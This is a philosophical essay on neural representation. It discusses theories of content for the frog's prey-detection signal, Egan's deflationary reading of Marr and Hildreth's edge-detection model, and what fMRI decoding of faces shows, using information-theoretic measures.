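A drawback of Neander's account is that a frog snapping at a pellet has made no visual mistake. Many early writers thought this alone ruled out her answer. But errors remain possible, because a damaged frog may snap at a looming hand or at its own limbs. Ewert's toads with a damaged pretectum, which turned towards the broadside bar, seem to be another example. Neander's theory is also limited in scope. Tomorrow can't cause anyone to think about it, so the theory needs some further account of how such thoughts build on perception.

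Fodor denied that natural selection has to favour one of these answers. If flies and small dark moving things always go together in the frog's habitat, he argued, a mechanism for catching one is equally a mechanism for catching the other. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes, which is why hearts are for pumping blood and not for making a sound. That is right, but Neander herself showed that it doesn't settle the frog's case. She imagines a gene that spread among antelopes because it changed their haemoglobin. This increased their oxygen uptake, which let them graze on higher ground, where they fed better. Every step helped to spread the gene. Likewise, the frog's mechanism spread both because it responded to small dark moving things and because this got the frog fed.

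Which description to use seems to depend on what one wants to explain. "Small dark moving thing" predicts what the frog will snap at next, and "food" explains why snapping at such things was worthwhile. Neuroscientists use both kinds of description. In *Retinotectal circuitry of larval zebrafish is adapted to detection and pursuit*, Förster, Helmbrecht and colleagues describe certain cells in the tectum of young zebrafish as serving to detect prey at a distance, and in the same sentence report that the cells tend to respond to small objects.

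Several philosophers have therefore stopped trying to choose one candidate. Nicholas Agar combines them into "small dark moving food". David Papineau and Daniel Dennett think that the content of so simple a state may be indeterminate, and that this isn't a problem. It would be a problem if human thought were indeterminate in the same way, since a person can tell the thought that something is food from the thought that it is small and dark. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes a consensus that none of the many proposed solutions is convincing. In an exchange on a philosophy blog, *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan says that informational and teleological theories don't pick out contents as fine-grained as those we take mental representations to have. Egan draws the deflationary conclusion that scientists assign the content, while Gualtiero Piccinini looks for the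 missing precision in the animal's continuing interaction with its surroundings.

### Shea: the task whose success content explains

In the 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Nicholas Shea begins with the behaviour that content is supposed to explain. In Shea's sense, an animal has a task if it produces some outcome robustly, meaning from a range of starting points and despite disturbances, and if the outcome's good effects help explain why it does so. Frogs catch prey at many positions and distances, and they have kept the disposition to do so because catching prey feeds them. Evolution can stabilize an outcome in this way, and so can learning or the fact that the outcome keeps the individual alive.

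Shea then asks which relations between inner states and the world explain the animal's success at the task. The frog's signal correlates with many things, including light on the retina, small dark objects and food. Most of these correlations help explain success only through their connection to another one. The correlation with small dark objects helps explain how frogs got fed because such objects were often food, whereas the correlation with food explains it directly. If the task is getting fed, this suggests that the signal means "food there", which agrees with Millikan. Unlike her, Shea requires the signal itself to carry information about the condition it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this view as accepting that functions concern effects but adding a requirement about information.

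Starting from the task makes it clearer why anyone would mention content, but it moves some of the indeterminacy into the description of the task. If the frog's task is to hit small dark moving things, its success has a different explanation and its signal has a different content. Shea can fairly reply that hitting such things was stabilized only because it led to food, though this again relies on one cause in a chain of causes that all contributed.

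The wider notion of function also weakens an objection to theories that depend on history. Suppose a chance collision of particles produced an exact copy of a living frog. The copy would snap at flies just as well, but neither it nor its parts would have an evolutionary past, so on Millikan's and Neander's theories its signals would at first have no content. Donald Davidson invented the human version of this case, Swampman. Defenders of these theories reply that surprising verdicts about impossible coincidences don't refute a theory of what content is in real animals. On Shea's account, the copy's signals also lack content at first, but they can acquire it once catching flies has helped the copy survive.

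In *What does it mean to represent?*, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) object that a frog's evolutionary history is outside the frog and can't cause anything inside it. They conclude that a system represents something only if it can discover its own mistakes, as you can when what you took for a snake turns out to be a rope. They are right that history isn't a present cause, but this is equally true of hearts, whose history doesn't pump blood. On Dretske's distinction, history can explain why an animal has certain wiring without helping to cause each movement. Human thought may require the ability to discover one's own mistakes, but a map can be wrong without having that ability.

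### Hutto and Myin's hard problem of content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think that all these theories fail at an earlier point. They call the task of explaining content in terms acceptable to natural science the hard problem of content. Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020), in *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?*, describe it as the problem of specifying the nature and origins of semantic content. Hutto and Myin accept that flies reliably cause the frog's signal and that evolution selected the signal for causing snapping. They deny that this gives the signal the further job of "saying that 'things stand thus and so'". They argue that covariation isn't content, and that a state selected for guiding a response to flies may guide it well or badly without being true or false. On their view, the frog's signal is directed at flies but doesn't describe them, because content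 arises only with social practices of making claims.

Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, find two demands in this argument. The first is that a contentful state must be capable of truth and falsity. They agree that adding a function to a correlation may not achieve this, which is a problem for Dretske and Neander. Millikan, however, defines content by the joint functioning of a signal's producer and user, which evolved together, rather than as a correlation with a function added. This joint functioning determines which state of affairs the signal is supposed to correspond to, and that state of affairs is the signal's truth condition. The frog's signal is true if a fly is there and false if the moving dot is a shadow, and its falsity explains why the frog goes hungry.

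Hutto and Myin could answer that "false" here just means "unsuccessful". The best reply draws on Mann and Pain's remarks about accidental correctness. A faulty visual system might fire at random just as a fly passes, and the signal would then be correct although its producer had malfunctioned. In the pellet case, the frog's eye works perfectly but, on Millikan's theory, the signal is still false. Truth therefore differs from proper functioning, as one would expect if the signal really had a truth condition.

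John Haugeland argued that biology can't supply the right kind of error. Imagine birds that avoid yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous ones are yellow. The birds' visual system also responds to a rare pattern of red and green stripes, so the whole species avoids some harmless striped butterflies. Haugeland says we can't call this mistaking stripes for yellow, since only the birds' normal response picks out yellow as the target. He thinks genuine representation needs a commitment to how objects must behave. Mann and Pain reply that such a commitment might itself rest on functions acquired through learning or culture, which is possible, but they don't show how. Millikan has a more direct answer in this case, because the birds avoid butterflies in order to avoid poison. If their signal means "poisonous", the whole species can be wrong about the striped ones.

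The other demand is that a state with content present its object in a particular way. Someone can believe that the morning star is bright without believing that the evening star is, although both are the planet Venus. Hutto and Myin argue that biological facts can't determine the description under which a frog's signal picks out its target. This is close to the older problem of whether the signal represents a fly, food or a small dark thing. Mann and Pain answer that teleosemantics needn't meet the demand, because Millikan explains cases like the morning star without supposing that thoughts present their objects under descriptions.

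Without the second demand, the dispute about the frog looks largely verbal, as Mann and Pain suspect. Both sides accept the same mechanism and the same evolutionary function, but they differ over whether to call the result truth. Rupert would let science decide. A theorist may define indication mathematically, even if the word normally means something else, provided the resulting theory explains behaviour. But Rupert admits that one can't simply stipulate that something is a mental representation. Besides guiding movement, the state must belong to a system that produces intelligent behaviour, and it must have acquired its role through distinctively cognitive processes, such as learning from error. A frog's inborn snap probably doesn't meet these conditions, though the hand-fed toad's response comes closer.

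The objection remains stronger against attempts to explain human belief in the same way. A truth condition that doesn't distinguish food from small dark things may be good enough for catching flies, but not for a person who knows that the thing on the hook is small, dark and moving, and wonders whether it is food.

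## Edge detection in early vision: content as a description that scientists add

Dretske, Millikan and Neander disagree about what the frog's signal means, but all three think that nature determines its meaning. Frances Egan thinks that scientists assign the meaning, by choosing whichever description suits what they are trying to explain. Her main example is a model of how the visual system finds edges, which drew on recordings from the brains of cats.

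### Cells that respond to lines

In 1958 Hubel and Wiesel showed cats light and dark spots while listening to single neurons in the visual cortex through a loudspeaker, but the neurons stayed silent. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, recounts that after several hours with one cell they slid a black dot into the instrument that projected the spots, and the cell "went off like a machine gun". The cell was responding to a faint line of shadow cast on the retina by the edge of the dot's glass slide, not to the dot itself. It fired when that line moved across the retina at a particular angle.

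*Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) reports recordings from forty cats. The anaesthetised cats faced a screen a metre and a half away. A drug kept their eyes still while the researchers shone patterns of white light on the screen.

Hubel and Wiesel gave the name "simple cells" to some of the cells that respond best to one orientation. A simple cell's receptive field has regions where light excites the cell next to regions where light inhibits it. If the excitatory region is a long strip, a bar of light that fills the strip makes the cell fire. A tilted bar spills into the inhibitory regions, so the cell fires less. Uniform light has little effect because excitation and inhibition roughly cancel. To a first approximation, the cell adds up the light in its excitatory regions and subtracts the light in its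 inhibitory regions.

### Marr and Hildreth's model

In *Theory of Edge Detection* (1980), David Marr and Ellen Hildreth argued that a cell that only adds and subtracts light is neither an edge detector nor a bar detector. A cell with a bar-shaped receptive field would fire more for a bright edge than for a dim bar, so the rest of the brain could not tell from its firing that a bar was present. Marr and Hildreth therefore began by asking what any system would have to compute to get from an array of light intensities to a description of the edges in a scene.

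Their first step is to blur the image. Brightness changes at many scales, from the grain of a table to the gradual shading of a wall, and no single filter can handle them all. Blurring replaces the brightness of each point with a weighted average of the points around it. The weights follow a Gaussian, or bell curve, whose width σ determines how much detail survives. Marr and Hildreth wanted the blur to keep only a narrow range of scales. They also wanted each average to draw only on nearby points, because creases, scratches, shadows and outlines occur in particular places. These two aims conflict, and the Gaussian is the best compromise between them.

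The next step is to find where the blurred brightness changes most steeply. Suppose the brightness along a row of points is 10, 10, 12, 18, 24, 26, 26. The differences between neighbouring points are 0, 2, 6, 6, 2, 0, which are largest in the middle of the edge. The differences between those differences are 2, 4, 0, −4, −2. They go from positive on one side of the edge, through zero at its centre, to negative on the other side.

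For a continuous image, this second set of differences becomes a second derivative. An image has two dimensions, so Marr and Hildreth use the Laplacian, which adds the second derivatives in two perpendicular directions: ∇²I = ∂²I/∂x² + ∂²I/∂y², where I is the brightness at each point. The Laplacian treats all orientations alike, which saves the system from needing a separate filter for each one. The blur and the Laplacian can also be combined in a single filter:

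∇²G(r) = −(1/πσ⁴)(1 − r²/2σ²) exp(−r²/2σ²)

Here r is the distance from the filter's centre. The weights have one sign in the middle and the opposite sign in the surrounding ring. Many cells in the retina and in the relay station between the retina and the cortex have receptive fields of much the same shape.

Finally, the model marks the zero-crossings, the places where the filtered image changes sign. These trace the visible outlines in a photograph well, but *Zero Crossing Detector*, a guide to image processing, notes that they also occur in places that are hard to associate with any edge. Marr and Hildreth deal with this by comparing the results of filters of at least two widths. If zero-crossings have the same position and orientation in filters of neighbouring sizes, the model attributes them to one physical cause, such as a change in depth, surface angle, reflectance or lighting. If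 a shadow lies across a change in reflectance, the zero-crossings from the coarse filter are usually displaced from those of the fine one, and the model records two causes.

Marr and Hildreth also suggested how neurons could do this. Some cells fire when the centre of their receptive field is brighter than its surroundings, and others when it is darker. If a cell of each kind is active at neighbouring points, the filtered image must pass through zero between them. A simple cell that fired only when a whole row of such pairs was active would pick out a short line of zero-crossings at one orientation. Such a cell would have to do more than add and subtract, contrary to Hubel and Wiesel's description of simple cells. Marr and Hildreth had some evidence for this, since simple cells are more sharply tuned to orientation than a purely additive cell would need to be. They still presented the circuit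 as a starting point, and Egan's argument depends only on the filter.

### Egan's distinction between theory and gloss

Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014) takes up Marr's view that the important description of the filter is mathematical. Neurons compute a function when one can pair their states with numbers so that the causal steps match the mathematics. For example, whenever an adding machine goes into the state paired with 2 and then the state paired with 3, this causes it to go into the state paired with 5. Egan calls these numbers the mathematical content of the states. The filter's inputs represent an array of values, and its outputs represent how those values change across the array.

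This description doesn't mention light or edges. The filter would compute the same function in a world where light behaved differently, or in an auditory system that used it to smooth a signal from the ears. To explain how the filter helps an animal see, scientists have to add facts about the animal's surroundings. For example, sharp changes in brightness that coincide at several scales usually come from the boundaries of objects or from changes in reflectance or lighting. Egan calls such facts the ecological component of the theory and counts them as part of the theory proper, along with the function, the steps by which the brain computes it, and the neural structures involved.

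Egan holds that the theory proper is enough to explain why the animal succeeds. A scientist who adds that the filter's output represents an edge is giving a gloss, an informal description that connects the computation to the ability that needed explaining, seeing what is where.

Egan extends this account to beliefs and perceptual experience in her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*. She condenses the account into three claims in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*. First, calling a state a representation doesn't presuppose a special relation between the state and what it is about. Second, content isn't essential to the state, since the same kind of state could have had a different content or none. Third, people always attribute content for some practical purpose, such as sorting a mechanism's responses into accurate ones and mistakes.

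An imaginary case supports the claim that content is not essential. A mechanism called Visua computes depth from the images in the eyes, and on Earth its states vary with the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an exact duplicate has states that vary with shadows, and tracking shadows helps the animals there to see what is around them. The two mechanisms have the same neurons and compute the same function. Scientists could describe both as representing "edgedows", a property that covers edges and shadows. This term would be as scientifically respectable as "edge", but readers on each planet would need further explanation to understand how their own vision works. Egan concludes that we use "edge" in our textbooks because it answers the questions of local readers.

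Egan's account leaves room for error. In dim light, someone may mistake a shadow for the edge of a step. The filter has computed its usual function correctly, but this time the result hasn't helped the person see what is there. The filter misrepresents the shadow as an edge only relative to the task of seeing. Her standard of correctness therefore comes from the ability scientists set out to explain, whereas Millikan's and Neander's comes from natural selection.

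Noam Chomsky went further, arguing that nothing in Marr's theory specifies what an internal state represents, and that talk of error reflects our parochial interests. Egan agrees that edges lie outside the theory proper, but thinks that without the gloss nobody could tell that the theory had explained seeing. She keeps edges outside the theory because, in her view, scientists make no progress in explaining how brains come to represent things if they assume from the start that parts of the brain do so.

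A reader of Egan's summary objected that content comes first, because scientists begin with an ability they have already described in terms of content. Egan answered that what the theory explains is described that way, but the explanation need not be. She is right. A physicist can similarly explain why ice is slippery without supposing that its molecules are slippery.

### Whether the same filter could mean something else

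Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, thinks that the comparison with hearing begs the question. The auditory system may compute the same function, but that leaves open whether its states are of the same kind as the visual system's, because what a state represents may be part of what makes it that kind of state. The same sort of barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and where. An altimeter in a cockpit could have measured something else, but that doesn't show that it fails to measure height.

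This is a good objection to one way of using Egan's second claim. The fact that a state could have had another content doesn't imply that its actual content is a matter of convenience. A dentist could have been a pilot, but she is a dentist whatever anyone finds it useful to call her. The barometer, however, measures height because people installed it for that purpose. Nobody installed the filter in the visual cortex, so a realist has to say what gives it its content instead. That leads back to theories of biological function, which have difficulty choosing one content for the frog's signal. Orlandi replies that failing to specify exactly what a state represents doesn't show that it represents nothing, and that some attributions are plainly worse than others. Egan's own story supports this, because her textbook author can choose a convenient description only from those the facts allow. The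 author can't tell readers on Earth that Visua represents shadows, since its states don't vary with shadows there.

Orlandi also doubts that mathematical content is really content. Pairing a neuron's states with numbers resembles pairing an object's mass with a number of grams, and nobody thinks that a seven-gram stone represents the number seven. Egan would accept much of this. She writes that there is little point in asking whether the neurons really represent particular vectors, because the numbers are a way of describing how one state causes another. Orlandi says that a realist will ask why the description works so well and answer that the system is computing with states that have content. But the stone's mass fits the scale because of how masses combine, not because of any content. The filter's fit with the mathematics could likewise depend only on how its neurons are connected.

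### Whether scientists can find the vehicles without the content

Mace and Roskies object to Egan's combination of realism about vehicles with pragmatism about content. Brains don't come divided into vehicles, so to find one, researchers look for activity that correlates with something they have chosen, such as a feature of the stimulus, and provisionally treat the activity as representing it. Later results may lead them to revise the vehicle, for example by deciding that the timing of a neuron's spikes matters as well as their rate, or that a whole population carries the signal rather than a single cell. Each revision depends on what they take the activity to represent. Mace and Roskies therefore regard putting content outside the theory as a verbal manoeuvre. They expect Egan's position to collapse into either pragmatism about vehicles as well or full realism.

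Egan can reply that scientists may need an idea to discover a mechanism without needing it to explain how the mechanism works. Mace and Roskies anticipate this reply and allow that a finished theory might describe the neurons in purely causal terms, but they object that it would leave out much of what scientists do. That objection matters if Egan is describing scientific practice, as she says she is, but it matters less to the question of whether neurons have content. Hubel and Wiesel found their cells by noticing what made them fire. For this they needed a correlation between firing and lines, which Egan's ecological component already includes. They did not need to assume that the firing represented lines or could misrepresent them.

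The harder part of the objection concerns where one vehicle ends and another begins. Researchers might be able to divide the same tissue into vehicles in several ways, and choose between them according to the content they have in mind. If so, the function the tissue computes would depend on that choice too. Egan would then have to show that the causal facts favour one division regardless of researchers' interests.

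*Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) raises a related worry about how to tell vehicles apart, using a well-known thought experiment. Oscar lives on Earth, and his twin lives on a planet where a different chemical looks and tastes like water. Egan says that "water" and "twater" pick out the same internal state in the twins, much as 212 and 100 pick out the same temperature on two scales. The review objects that the two numbers denote one property, whereas the two words denote different liquids. This seems to misread the comparison. The liquids correspond to the numbers, which also differ, and the twins' shared internal state corresponds to the temperature. But the comparison does assume that the twins share a psychological state, and philosophers who think such states depend partly on a person's surroundings deny this.

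### A case in which content might do explanatory work

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, tries to refute Egan by her own criteria. On Heemskerk's reading, Egan holds that content belongs to the theory proper only if scientists distinguish neural states partly by their content and something other than the scientists' convenience determines what that content is. Heemskerk argues that Le Chang and Doris Tsao's 2017 study of face-selective neurons in monkeys meets both conditions.

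Chang and Tsao described each face by fifty numbers. Half captured its shape, such as the height of the eyes, and half its appearance, such as the texture of the skin. In their model, a cell multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, an operation called a dot product. Some cells give most weight to shape and others to appearance. Because both kinds compute a dot product, Heemskerk concludes that Chang and Tsao must be distinguishing them by content.

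One could answer that cells with different weights compute different functions, just as doubling and tripling are different functions. Heemskerk replies that the weights are arbitrary numbers until someone mentions which facial features they correspond to. But Egan's ecological component already includes those correspondences. Heemskerk's own thought experiment also weakens the argument. Suppose all faces became flat and each gave off a distinctive sound, and the shape cells came to respond to these sounds. Heemskerk says that if the animal could still recognise faces, the function its cells computed would have changed, because their weights would now apply to sounds. If new weights make a new function here, then the shape cells and the appearance cells in Chang and Tsao's study also compute different functions.

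Heemskerk has a better argument about what determines content. Correlation is too permissive, since faces regularly occur together with hands, and hands play no part in recognising faces. So Heemskerk limits a state's content to what earlier stages of the brain can pick up and later stages can decode, a limit set by the brain rather than by anyone's convenience in describing it. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the cells it feeds respond to every rate above 50 as they do to 50. A researcher could tell the colours apart from the recording, but the rest of the brain could not, so the difference is not part of the content.

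The evidence that the face cells meet this condition is incomplete. Chang and Tsao showed that researchers could decode faces from the cells, and suggested that the monkey's brain does something similar. Heemskerk accepts that this suggestion needs testing. He also concedes that "face" is only a gloss in the study, because Chang and Tsao defined "shape" exactly but left "face" as an everyday word. By the same standard, Marr and Hildreth's filter might represent a sharp change in brightness at a certain scale, but calling this the boundary of an object would probably be a gloss. That would bring Heemskerk close to Egan, whose theory proper already includes how later processes use a state. The two would still disagree about whether a correlation that the brain can use amounts to content.

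### What talk of edges does for scientists

Mazviita Chirimuuta leaves open whether neural representations exist and asks why neuroscientists find it useful to talk about them. In *Evaluating Neural Representations*, she answers that such talk lets researchers skip the links between an object and a neuron's firing. She bases this answer on a comparison with evolutionary biology. A warbler starts migrating on a certain day because its hormone levels have changed, but a biologist can explain why warblers migrate at all by pointing to the food at their destination, without mentioning hormones. The biologist Ernst Mayr called these proximate and ultimate explanations. The word "represents" suits a similar shortcut in neuroscience because a picture can represent a face whatever the chain of causes between them, and even if the face doesn't exist.

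The comparison suggests that mentioning edges is slightly more than a convenience. Food at the destination helped to shape the warbler's habits, so a biologist's explanation of them would be incomplete without it. If edges play a similar part in explaining why the visual cortex is organised as it is, they are part of that explanation. But a biologist can cite the food without saying that the hormones represent it, so the comparison doesn't show that neurons have content.

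Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, also sets aside the question of what representation is, and proposes that the concept helps scientists to use the structure of one thing as a model of another. An engineer who thinks of voltages as representing 1s and 0s can use logic to plan a circuit. Archaeologists who study the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the positions of heavenly bodies, describe its gears in terms of the sun and moon, and so use astronomy as a model of the gears. Richmond reverses a slogan to say that, in the same way, "the environment models the brain." Scientists take relations in the environment, such as those between edges, shapes and objects, and look for causal steps in the brain that match them.

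Marr and Hildreth's beliefs about edges in the world shaped the mechanism they proposed. They chose the Gaussian partly because the things that cause changes in brightness have particular locations, and they combined filters of different sizes on the assumption that a single physical cause produces matching zero-crossings. Egan can class those beliefs as part of the ecological component, but her word "gloss" suggests something that scientists add once the model is finished, and Marr and Hildreth were thinking about edges before they had a model.

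On Richmond's account, when scientists call a response a misrepresentation, they mark it as a departure from the pattern they want to model. Mineralogists similarly call a crystal imperfect when it departs from the standard form. If the visual system occasionally mistakes a shadow for an edge, a scientist may leave the case out of the model as an aberration. If it does so regularly, the error may reveal how the mechanism works, and the scientist will want the model to reproduce it.

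Richmond offers this approach to deflationists as a way out of a dilemma. Critics say that if Egan's representations have content only in a trivial sense, she is an eliminativist, and if they have it in a serious sense, she is a realist. Richmond avoids the choice by giving no account of what it takes to be a representation. Ecologists can explain how a loss of trees affected the fish in a river without defining "tree" or "fish", and Richmond thinks neuroscientists can likewise make true claims about the brain without defining "representation".

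That is a reasonable way to study how scientists use the concept, but it is less satisfying as an account of error. Someone who trips because they took the edge of a step for a shadow has made a mistake whether or not any scientist is modelling their visual system. Richmond could say that the person made the mistake, and that scientists only borrow the word "mistake" for the neurons. A realist would ask whether the word also applies literally to the neurons, given their part in the fall.

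## Faces in the visual cortex: what decoding shows

In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun named the fusiform face area, which Favela and Machery later used in their survey. They scanned volunteers with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. In 12 of 15 people, a patch on the underside of the temporal lobe responded more strongly to faces than to everyday objects. In further tests, the patch also responded more to faces than to houses, scrambled faces or hands. This held even while the volunteers did a demanding matching task, so greater attention to faces probably doesn't explain the difference alone.

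Each of these tests compared a region's average response to two kinds of picture. A difference between the averages shows that the response carries some information about faces, but not how much. An average also hides any information in the pattern of activity across the region.

### Patterns for faces, chairs and shoes

Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001), in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, looked for such patterns. Six people lay in a scanner and viewed greyscale photographs of faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes and bottles, along with scrambled images. Each person completed twelve runs, each with one 24-second block per category. They had to notice when the same face or object appeared twice in a row from different angles.

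The scanner divides the brain into voxels, which in this study were blocks of tissue about 3.5 millimetres across. Haxby and colleagues kept the voxels on the underside of the temporal lobe whose signal differed between categories. For each category, they computed one pattern from the even-numbered runs and another from the odd-numbered runs. They checked whether, for example, the even-run pattern for chairs correlated more strongly with the odd-run pattern for chairs than with the odd-run pattern for shoes. If it did, they counted the comparison as a correct identification, which would happen 50 per cent of the time by guessing.

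The patterns identified the right category in 96 per cent of comparisons. There were no errors for faces, houses or scrambled images, and accuracy for bottles, the hardest category, was 90 per cent. In a stricter test, the right category had to beat all seven others at once. It did so 83 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent by chance.

To test whether these scores depended entirely on a few specialised regions, such as the face area, Haxby and colleagues removed every voxel that responded most strongly to either of the two categories they were comparing. Accuracy fell only to 94 per cent. When they also removed the neighbouring voxels, in case the signal had blurred across the boundary, accuracy was still 92 per cent. When they used only the voxels that responded most strongly to faces, the patterns identified the category in 83 per cent of comparisons and did better than chance for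 every category except shoes.

Haxby and colleagues concluded that the representation of a face is spread over a wide stretch of cortex and overlaps with the representations of other things. On this view, weak responses matter as well as strong ones. They compared this to colour vision, where a hue that strongly excites red-green neurons looks more orange or more violet depending on small responses in yellow-blue neurons. They also reanalysed data from an earlier experiment and found that they could use the patterns for photographs to identify the category of line drawings, and the reverse, so the patterns don't just reflect the brightness or contrast typical of one kind of photograph.

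The study does not rule out neurons that respond only to faces. A voxel pools the activity of a great many neurons, so, as Haxby and colleagues acknowledge, such cells could lie among others that distinguish cats from chairs. In *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, Cowell and Cottrell trained an artificial network on six categories of photographs and analysed its activity as if it had come from a scanner. The results were consistent both with Haxby's study and with a 2002 study by Mona Spiridon and Kanwisher that seemed to contradict it. If one mechanism can produce both sets of results, neither is good evidence for a particular mechanism.

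It is also uncertain whether the face area responds specifically to faces. Some researchers think it helps people recognize any kind of thing they are expert in, and that it responds to faces because most people are expert in them. To test this, experimenters train volunteers to tell apart invented figures known as Greebles. If the area responds to Greebles after training, the cause may be the training or the figures' resemblance to faces. *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles a result...* (2023) describes the dispute as continuing.

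### Sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality

A decoder can succeed with very different kinds of neural response. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, distinguish four relations that researchers look for when they claim that a response represents a feature: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. The first three are defined using information theory, which starts from a measure of uncertainty, while functionality concerns cause and effect.

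That measure is entropy, H. It is high when a variable has many values that are about equally likely. A toss of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, a toss of a two-headed coin has zero bits, and a variable with four equally likely values has two bits. In general, H(x) = −Σ p(xᵢ) log₂ p(xᵢ), where p(xᵢ) is the probability of the value xᵢ.

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces your uncertainty about another. In symbols, I(x;y) = H(x) − H(x|y), where H(x|y) is the uncertainty about x that remains once you know y. It is zero if the variables are independent. It is also the same in both directions, so a response carries as much information about a picture as the picture does about the response.

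Let s be the feature of interest, such as whether a picture shows a face, let r be the neural response, and let n be the other features, such as the lighting.

Sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)

This is the share of uncertainty about the feature that the response removes. If it is 1, you can infer the feature from the response without error.

Specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)

This is the share of the variation in the response that goes with the feature. Noise lowers it, and so does anything else that affects the response, such as drowsiness. (Doctors use the words "sensitivity" and "specificity" for the accuracy of diagnostic tests, which is a different thing.)

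Invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s)

Here one holds the feature fixed and measures how much of the remaining variation in the response is associated with n. If none is, invariance is 1.

A response is functional if it makes information about the feature available to later processing or behaviour. There is no equivalent formula for this, because the response and the behaviour could be statistically related only through a common cause.

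### A response to faces and lighting

Suppose each picture shows a face or a house and is bright or dim, with a separate toss of a fair coin deciding each feature. A neural response has a different value for each of the four combinations, for example 5 spikes for a dim house, 10 for a bright house, 15 for a dim face and 20 for a bright face.

Seeing the response reduces your uncertainty about whether the picture shows a face from one bit to zero, so sensitivity is 1/1 = 1. The response has four equally likely values, which gives it an entropy of two bits. Only one of those bits concerns the face, so specificity is 1/2 = 0.5. When the picture shows a face, the response can still be either 15 or 20 spikes. Lighting accounts for all of this one bit of variation, so invariance is 1 − 1/1 = 0.

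One decoder would pick out the faces every time and another would pick out the bright pictures every time, because sensitivity is 1 and specificity is 0.5 for both faces and lighting. These numbers are no more evidence that the response represents faces than that it represents lighting.

Two variations help show what each measure adds. In one, random noise replaces the effect of the lighting, so the response still has two possible values for each kind of picture. In the other, the response has only two values and is high for bright faces and dim houses. The last row of the table gives conditional sensitivity, I(s;r|n) / H(s|n), which is the sensitivity to faces once you know the lighting.

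| | Faces and lighting | Faces and noise | Bright faces and dim houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to faces | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Specificity to faces | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Invariance to lighting | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sensitivity to faces, given the lighting | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Sensitivity and specificity are the same in the first two cases, and only invariance distinguishes the response that tracks lighting from the noisy one. The last column is a version of an example that Pohl and colleagues use to show that a feature can seem to be missing when it isn't. No decoder could separate faces from houses using this response alone, but anyone who also knew the lighting could do it perfectly. If the response represents anything, it represents the combination of category and lighting.

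The measures also depend on which pictures the researcher shows. If 90 per cent of the pictures in the original example were bright, the lighting would have an entropy of only about 0.47 bits, and specificity to faces would rise from 0.5 to about 0.68, even though the neurons would behave exactly as before. A specificity score therefore describes a response to a particular set of pictures and may not hold for what an animal sees outside the laboratory.

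Leaving out a feature altogether can be worse. Pohl and colleagues imagine researchers who look for neurons that represent the ripeness of apples, using a variety whose ripe apples tend to be red. A response to redness would then look like a response to ripeness. The researchers could separate the two by varying colour and ripeness independently, but this only works for features they have thought of. The dispute over Greebles involves the same problem, because a response to a figure could reflect its likeness to a face or the viewer's expertise with it.

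Real disputes are often about invariance. Neurons in the parietal cortex respond to the number of items in a display, and they continue to do so across many changes in appearance and even between sights and sounds. But one fMRI study found that the number a patch of cortex responded to most strongly changed with the size of the items. Pohl and colleagues suggest that these neurons may represent number alone only when the task requires it, and otherwise a mixture of number and size.

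The same distinctions help compare the two face experiments. Kanwisher's group found that the average response of the face area distinguishes faces from other things. Haxby's group found that the pattern of response within the voxels that respond most to faces also differs between cats, chairs and bottles. If s is whether the picture shows a face, that pattern is not perfectly specific to s, and it is not invariant to which object appears when there is no face. Both findings can be true because a response can distinguish faces from other objects and still vary between those objects.

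Pohl and colleagues believe neuroscientists already agree implicitly on what characterizes representation. Favela and Machery's survey only partly supports this, since respondents gave weight to selectivity but little or none to function.

### What a decoder measures

A pattern across many neurons can take an enormous number of values, so researchers often have too little data to estimate these quantities directly. They usually estimate sensitivity from how well a decoder performs on data it was not trained on. A poor decoder misses information, so its performance gives only a lower bound on the true sensitivity. For example, a linear decoder might detect no information about face size in a neuron that fires fast for very small and very large faces and slowly for those in between.

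This makes success more informative than failure. If a decoder does better than chance, the response carries some information about the feature, but if it doesn't, the information may be absent or the decoder may be unsuitable. Comparisons are also risky, because when a decoder distinguishes faces better than it distinguishes chairs, the response may be more sensitive to faces, or the decoder may be better suited to how the response varies with them.

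Sensitivity is also a poor guide to what an area of the brain contributes. As the retina's case showed, processing cannot add information, so sensitivity to object category can only stay the same or fall along the visual pathway, while specificity and invariance tend to rise. A sophisticated enough decoder can identify the category of object someone is viewing from activity in early visual areas, but populations of neurons further along respond to the category even when the object's orientation changes. Baker and colleagues describe a similar ideal in machine learning, where the best representation for a task keeps all the information the task requires and discards the rest.

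### From decoding to use

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, identify an inference behind much of this research, which they call the decoder's dictum. According to the dictum, being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They argue that this is false, because a decoder works on a recording outside the brain, and the brain may never use the differences that the decoder exploits.

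If activity in one area spills over into neighbouring tissue that plays no part in recognising faces, researchers could decode faces from that tissue, perhaps with great accuracy, even though the person would recognise faces just as well without it. A better decoder wouldn't solve this problem, because it would only provide better evidence that the tissue is sensitive to faces.

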